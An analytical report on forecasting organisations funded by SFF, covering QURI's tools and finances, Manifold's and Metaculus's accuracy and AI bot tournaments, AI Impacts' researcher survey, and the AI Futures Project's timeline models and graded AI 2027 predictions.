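Gooen launched RoastMyPost in December 2025 and expected to spend about a third of the following year on it, but six months later he was leaving. QURI is keeping RoastMyPost online with security updates. Squiggle Hub, which Squiggle AI runs on, is also staying up, but QURI's closing notice doesn't mention Squiggle AI by name.

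The Longterm Wiki is also Gooen's, but it is not clearly a QURI product. He described it as an experiment between an official wiki and a personal project, and QURI's lists of tools to keep or close don't include it. Claude writes all of it, at roughly $3 to $6 for a basic page, and Gooen warned that any percentage or grade without a citation might be a guess. In June 2026, he also put online his unpublished drafts and notes going back to 2017.

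### Research, money and SFF's share of the credit

QURI also published more than 90 posts on the Effective Altruism Forum. Some assessed funders, including a critical review of Open Philanthropy's spending on criminal justice reform and a look back at what early grantees of the Long-Term Future Fund had achieved. The criminal justice review received 308 points from readers, about twice as many as the announcement of Squiggle, according to the forum's *Quantified Uncertainty Research Institute* page. Points measure what forum readers liked and are a poor guide to what anyone used, but they suggest that QURI's writing reached at least as many people as its software.

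QURI always had a small budget. Cause IQ lists expenses of $278,862 for 2023 and year-end assets of $303,997. The listed income of only $1,498 is misleading because Rethink Priorities, a larger research charity, became QURI's fiscal sponsor that year and could receive grants on its behalf. QURI may also have spent more than its own filing shows.

Even at the rate in the filing, SFF's $461,000 in 2022 would have paid for about 20 months of work, and its $62,000 in 2024 for less than three months. The 2024 grant was smaller than Gooen's pay, which Cause IQ lists as $68,719, and could not have supported a team. QURI shrank to one main worker over the next year or so.

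Gooen said he left because of a lack of money for computing, a growing belief that advanced AI might arrive soon, and the chance to do more good at Google DeepMind. He did not blame SFF, but he said raising money was difficult, even though QURI had mostly asked for much less than $1 million at a time. Most funders in effective altruism had come to focus on fields such as technical AI safety and biological risks. Two that had taken an interest in QURI's kind of work, the Future Fund and Coefficient Giving's forecasting fund, closed fairly quickly. SFF's smaller grant was part of this wider loss of support. QURI said in 2025 that with more time and money it would probably have done more to test Squiggle AI.

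SFF's total giving is slightly uncertain. The EA Forum page lists over $650,000 by June 2022, but the grants of $60,000 in 2020 and $461,000 in 2022 add up to only $521,000. The poorly documented 2020 grant may explain the difference. By either figure, SFF was a major donor and gave much more than the Future Fund, which gave $200,000. The Long-Term Future Fund, Coefficient Giving, the Foresight Institute and several individuals also contributed.

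Because SFF gave general support, its dollars can't be matched to particular tools. SFF did not fund the creation of Guesstimate, which existed three years before the fund did, though its money may have helped keep the site online. The evidence that SFF contributed is strongest for Squiggle and Squiggle Hub, since the $461,000 came within months of Squiggle's release and was large enough to pay for much of the work that followed. Whether QURI would have built them anyway depends on what its other donors would have done, and the most generous of those known in 2022, the Future Fund, no longer existed by the end of that year.

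## What the forecasting platforms and AI forecasting groups produced

Most of SFF's other forecasting grantees publish predictions of events. There is much better evidence about the accuracy of these predictions than about whether they changed anyone's decisions.

### Manifold

Manifold is a prediction market where people bet with a play currency called mana. Users write the questions, and traders buy YES or NO shares in the answers. A YES share pays one mana if the event happens and nothing if it doesn't, so its price can be read as a probability.

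Manifold's software sells traders shares from a pool, so they don't have to wait for somebody to take the other side of a bet. In the simplest version, the number of YES shares in the pool multiplied by the number of NO shares has to stay constant, and the probability of YES is the fraction of the pool's shares that are NO. Suppose the pool holds 100 of each, so the probability is 50%, and a trader bets 50 mana on YES. The software turns the mana into 50 shares of each kind and adds them to the pool. It then gives the trader YES shares until the product is back at 10,000. The trader gets 83.3 shares, which leaves 66.7 YES and 150 NO in the pool and raises the probability to 69%. Anyone who thinks 69% is too high can expect to profit by betting NO.

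The US midterm elections of November 2022 took place a few months after SFF's first Manifold grant. First Sigma's *What can we learn from scoring different election forecasts?* ranks Metaculus first and FiveThirtyEight, which built a statistical model from polls, second. Manifold, which uses play money, came third with a score near the average, ahead of the real-money markets Polymarket and PredictIt. Play money was evidently no great handicap, but the races in one election tend to go the same way, so this is closer to one test than to dozens. *Predictive Performance on Metaculus vs Manifold Markets*, which compares forecasts on questions that appeared on both sites, also has Metaculus ahead, but raises the possibility that Manifold would have won with as many forecasters.

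Manifold has had more trouble earning income. Its *Why pivot*, which explains its 2024 change of business model, gives total mana sales as about $130,000. SFF's 2023 recommendation of $1,241,000 was more than nine times that. Users could also turn mana into donations to charity, and Manifold was on track to pay out over $500,000 this way, mostly from another grant. Manifold cut mana's donation value and added "sweepstakes", a legal structure that let users win cash without Manifold counting as a betting site.

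Manifold told its investors in March 2025 that it had shut down its sweepstakes and gone back to play money. Fewer people had used the sweepstakes than it hoped, they made the site confusing, and looser US regulation had favored established real-money markets such as Kalshi. By then Manifold had three staff. It planned to earn money from a job board and from forecasting tournaments paid for by technology and finance companies, since many of its users worked at such firms. This business would depend on finding talented forecasters, and could succeed even if no company ever acted on a Manifold price. Neither document includes an example of a decision that Manifold's forecasts had changed.

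### Metaculus

Metaculus users post probabilities instead of trading in a market, and the site combines their forecasts. For a yes-or-no question, it takes the median, giving more weight to recent forecasts. If five people say 10%, 20%, 30%, 60% and 90% at the same time, the site shows 30%, whereas the average would be 42%. The median keeps one extreme forecaster from moving the result much. For a question with several possible answers, Metaculus takes the median for each answer and rescales them to add up to 100%. For a numerical question, it averages the forecasters' whole distributions.

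Accuracy on AI matters most to SFF, and the record there is modest. In an earlier analysis of its AI questions, Metaculus disputed a claim that its yes-or-no forecasts were close to chance. It replied that the claim held only for a small subset of its questions, or if a Brier score of 0.207 counted as no better than a coin flip. Always answering 50% scores 0.25, so 0.207 is only somewhat better than guessing. Metaculus added that its forecasters had done better on numerical questions.

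Since 2024 Metaculus has also run AI forecasting tournaments, now called FutureEval. Developers enter bots that use language models to research and answer questions, and compete for prizes worth $175,000 a year (Metaculus, *FutureEval*, 2026). Ten paid professionals, called Pro Forecasters, answer some of the same questions, and the bots do not see their forecasts.

In the spring 2026 tournament, Metaculus ran 62 of the 173 bots, and outside developers entered the rest. The Pros answered 99 of the 297 scored questions. Each Metaculus bot gave one language model a summary of recent news and fixed instructions to consider how much time was left, what would happen if nothing changed, and how the event might or might not happen. The winning entry, GreeneiBot2, ran several kinds of research in parallel and combined repeated forecasts. For the first time, none of Metaculus's simple bots reached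 the top ten, which suggests that the software around a model had come to matter, though luck also affects the rankings.

Metaculus then pools the forecasts of the ten best bots, chosen using only questions the Pros did not answer, and compares them with the Pros' pooled forecasts. On a yes-or-no question, the bot team's score is 100 times the natural logarithm of the ratio of its probability for the actual outcome to the Pro team's. A score of zero means the teams did equally well. If the Pros gave the outcome 60% and the bots 49%, the bots score about −20.

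| Season | Bot team's average score against the Pros | Statistically clear win for the Pros |
|---|---|---|
| Q3 2024 | −11.3 | yes |
| Q4 2024 | −8.9 | no |
| Q1 2025 | −17.7 | yes |
| Q2 2025 | −20.03 | yes |
| Spring 2026 | −1.25 | no |
| Summer 2026 | −0.26 | no |

*FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026), which Metaculus released on December 1, is the source of the summer figures. A margin of 0.26 is like the difference between 60% and 59.8%. This small margin doesn't show that the teams are equally good, because the reported p-value of 0.935 implies a standard error of about 3.2 points. The Pros could really be ahead by more than six points, or behind by about six. The spring result was more precise, with a 95% confidence interval from −4.87 to 2.37. The Pros had the better forecast on 64% of the spring questions, but the bots tended to win by more when they won.

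Individual Pros still do well. In the summer, four of the ten beat every individual bot, down from nine in the spring. Adding more bots to the team doesn't help. The team of all 274 bots scored −12.08, apparently because weak bots lowered its score.

The Forecasting Research Institute, which runs a rival test called ForecastBench, reached a similar conclusion. Its July 2026 *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reported that the best AI systems were probably level with superforecasters, people chosen for their exceptional forecasting records. Good Judgment, a company that sells superforecasters' predictions, disagreed. Its *Not So Fast* argued that an AI tied to market prices will follow the market when the market overreacts to news, and that language models had not matched superforecasters in the company's own client work, though it called the sample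 small. It also cited the Pros' large leads on Metaculus, but results from the 2026 seasons have since weakened that argument.

*The Copier Line*, a statistical critique of ForecastBench, notes that the test shows forecasters the current market price on some questions. Of 527 entrants, 442 scored worse than that price and none demonstrably beat it. A system could therefore look as good as a superforecaster on those questions by copying the price. The Metaculus result is better evidence of forecasting skill because the Pros' answers were hidden, though bots could still find other people's forecasts online.

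Robert de Neufville, a forecaster, thought in 2025 that AI couldn't compete with the best people, but he later changed his mind. His *Tetlock Among the Machines* (2026) notes that AI agents held five of the top ten places in the Metaculus Cup that August. He works with a company that makes one of those agents.

SFF recommended its $750,000 for Metaculus in 2025, so the last two seasons came after the grant. Their results are useful public evidence about AI's abilities, and cheap forecasts as good as a professional's could eventually make forecasting worth using in many more decisions. But most of the questions would not themselves help with decisions such as how a government should regulate AI. One, for example, asked how many cars Tesla would deliver in a quarter.

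### AI Impacts

AI Impacts is best known for surveying AI researchers about when they expect machines to outperform people. SFF recommended $546,000 for the group in the second half of 2022. The group's largest survey, in late 2023, had 2,778 respondents who had published at leading AI conferences or in a leading journal, about 15% of those contacted. Katja Grace and colleagues published the results as *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024).

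Respondents gave dates or probabilities for a milestone, and the researchers fitted a curve to each person's answers and averaged the curves. The combined forecast gave a 50% chance that machines would be able to do every task better and more cheaply than human workers by 2047. A year earlier, the date for the same question had been 2060. The forecast moved 13 years during one year of rapid progress, which suggests that respondents were reacting to events about as much as anticipating them.

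The wording mattered even more. When the question was about every *occupation* becoming fully automatable, the 50% date was 2116, 69 years later. An occupation is made up of tasks, so the two dates should be close together. People's answers also implied later dates when they were asked for the probability by a given year than when they were asked for the year matching a given probability.

The survey's most quoted figure has the same problem. The median respondent gave a 5% chance that AI would cause human extinction or a similarly permanent and severe loss of power. In another group of respondents, the median chance that this would happen because people cannot control AI was 10%. That event can't be more likely than the broader one that includes it. The answers are good evidence that many researchers took the danger seriously in 2023, but they are not good evidence of how large it is.

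It is too early to score most of the long-range forecasts, and the survey now matters mainly as a record of opinion before the advances of the three years that followed. Campaigners and journalists used it widely to argue that worry about AI was not a fringe view. This influenced the debate, though it is hard to connect with a particular decision. AI Impacts is still active, and SFF recommended $351,000 for it in 2026.

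### The AI Futures Project

Daniel Kokotajlo founded the AI Futures Project after leaving OpenAI in 2024. Its most famous work, *AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025), is a quantitative scenario in which a fictional company, OpenBrain, automates first its programming and then its research, and reaches superintelligence by the end of 2027. Kokotajlo and his colleagues drew on trends, wargames and expert comments, and wrote the scenario one period at a time until it reached an ending. They then discarded that draft and started again, and later added a second, more hopeful ending.

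The authors' modal year, the single most likely one, was 2027. Their medians were later because they put more than half the probability on the years after it, but many readers took 2027 to be the date the authors expected. According to Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027*, Kokotajlo's median had already moved to 2028 by publication. Eli Lifland, who led much of the forecasting, had a median of 2030 for an AI better than the best human programmers.

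The timeline model relied heavily on the "time horizon" to forecast when that would happen. An AI's time horizon is the length of task it can complete with a given reliability, measured by how long the task takes a person. METR, a group that tests AI systems, had found that time horizons were doubling every few months. The AI Futures Project assumed in some of its simulations that each doubling would take 10% less time than the last.

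The main criticism was that this assumption largely determined the forecast. If the first doubling takes six months and each later one takes 10% less time than the one before, infinitely many doublings fit into 60 months, and the first ten take 39. Starting from tasks one sixtieth as long would require about six more doublings, but would delay the result by only ten months, compared with three years at a steady pace. The forecast therefore barely depended on how capable AI was at the start, and there was little evidence for the acceleration itself.

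Lifland accepted some of the criticisms and corrected the write-up, but defended the general approach. The group also admitted that a graph it had shared contained an error. FutureSearch, a forecasting company that had contributed estimates to the project, had expected slower progress from the start because of research bottlenecks, companies' commercial incentives and government intervention. A year later, FutureSearch found many of the scenario's details "scarily close" to reality.

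In December 2025 the AI Futures Project replaced its model with the *AI Futures Model* (2025), which put full automation of coding three to five years later, largely because the group now expected AI to speed up research less before that point. But in the group's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), Kokotajlo's median for automated coding moved earlier, from late 2029 to mid-2028.

By August the group had also largely given up on time horizons as its main measure. Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026), in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, acknowledged that nobody knew what time horizon would correspond to automated coding and that people disagreed strongly about whether the trend would accelerate. They preferred "uplift", the factor by which AI speeds up programmers. Their simple version assumes that uplift minus one grows exponentially:

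U(t) = 1 + (U₀ − 1) × 2^(t/d)

Here U₀ is today's uplift, t is the time from now and d is the doubling time. Kokotajlo estimated an uplift of 2 today, a doubling time of five months, and an uplift of 20 when coding is automated. Uplift minus one then has to grow from 1 to 19, which takes 4.2 doublings, or about 21 months, so coding would be automated in May 2028. If today's uplift were only 1.2, the same calculation would give the spring of 2029. This model is easier to debate than the old one, but its inputs are still uncertain. They come partly from surveys of AI companies' employees, who may overestimate how much AI helps them.

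The largest revision came on November 10, 2026. METR had estimated that Anthropic was making AI progress about twice as fast as its historical rate, and guessed that AI was responsible for around 80% of the acceleration. From these figures, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) calculated in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* that AI alone was speeding up progress by a factor of 1.7, about five months ahead of the scenario. All of them now expected a "superhuman AI researcher", one that a company would prefer to its entire human research staff, in 2027 unless someone deliberately slowed AI development.

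This partly vindicates the 2025 scenario and counts against the model that replaced it. Less than three months earlier, even the group's most aggressive forecast had put the chance of a speedup that large by November at under 4%. The new forecast depends heavily on one estimate about one company, and METR would not have been surprised by any figure from 1.3 to 3 for the overall speedup. The forecasters warned that they had published in a hurry and might have made modeling errors.

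Unlike most scenarios, *AI 2027* made enough specific claims for its authors to grade them. The table gives some results from the AI Futures Project's *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026) and the August update.

| Subject | *AI 2027* | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Best score on SWE-bench Verified, a coding test, mid-2025 | 85% | 74.5% |
| Leading company's annualized revenue, end of 2025 | $18 billion | about $20 billion (OpenAI) |
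| Leading company valued at $500 billion | June 2025 | by October 2025 |
| Leading US company's lead over its US rivals, late 2025 | 3 to 9 months | 0 to 2 months |
| Chinese models' lag behind the best US ones, mid-2026 | about 6 months | about 4 months |
| China merges its AI projects, mid-2026 | yes | no sign of it |

In February 2026, the group estimated that measurable progress in 2025 had been about 65% as fast as predicted. Averaging the individual predictions instead of the categories produced 75%, but the group thought this gave computing power too much weight. By August its estimate was 70% to 90%. It thought the early-2026 section on coding automation had been very accurate and the mid-2026 section, on China and on security at AI companies, much less accurate.

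The group was grading its own predictions, and the result depends on which measures it used. A critic at Second Thoughts pointed out that uplift, the measure closest to the scenario's central claim, had reached only 17% of the predicted level by the group's own estimate. The 65% figure mostly reflected measures such as benchmark scores and data centers. The group answered that AI companies' revenue had since overtaken the prediction. Revenue shows that customers found the systems valuable, but it is weaker evidence that AI was speeding up research. METR's later estimate addresses that question more directly.

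US Vice President JD Vance said in a May 2025 *New York Times* interview that he had read the scenario. No other grantee here has such strong evidence of attention, but Vance did not describe a policy that the scenario changed. The group has since moved closer to policy work with a second scenario, *AI 2040*, and proposals for slowing AI development in the United States.

### The smaller and changed grantees

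Ought's main product was Elicit, a research assistant that finds academic papers and pulls their findings into tables. Elicit became a separate company in September 2023, with $9 million from investors, a few months after SFF's last grant to Ought. The grants thus helped start a product that people pay for, but its commercial success doesn't show whether Ought's original idea of breaking hard questions into checkable pieces makes AI safer.

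Sage Future runs AI Digest, a site that explains AI progress through demonstrations. At the start of 2025, AI Digest asked people to predict AI results for the year. *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress*, which Epoch AI wrote with AI Digest and the AI Futures Project, reviews the answers. The respondents, who follow AI closely, expected a top score of 88% on SWE-bench Verified, but the actual figure was 81%. They also expected the leading AI companies to earn only about half the revenue they did.

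Sentinel's small team of forecasters, led by the former QURI researcher Nuño Sempere, goes through the news each week for signs of a coming catastrophe and publishes probabilities. A group like this would be valuable mainly in a rare emergency, so it is hard to tell from years of quiet reports whether it would give useful warning.

On the Social Science Prediction Platform, researchers describe a study and collect forecasts of its results before announcing them. The forecasts show whether a finding is surprising, which is hard to judge afterward, when almost any result can seem obvious. They could also help an agency choose which programs to test, and Vivalt's unfinished work on measuring the value of forecasts to organizations is relevant to that choice.

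The Unjournal's evaluators mostly assess working papers in economics and related fields, without waiting for a journal to publish them. They give each rating a range to show their uncertainty, and predict the quality of the journal that will publish the paper. Those predictions can be checked, but they only test how well evaluators anticipate journal editors' decisions. It is harder to tell whether the ratings lead funders or charities to rely on better research.
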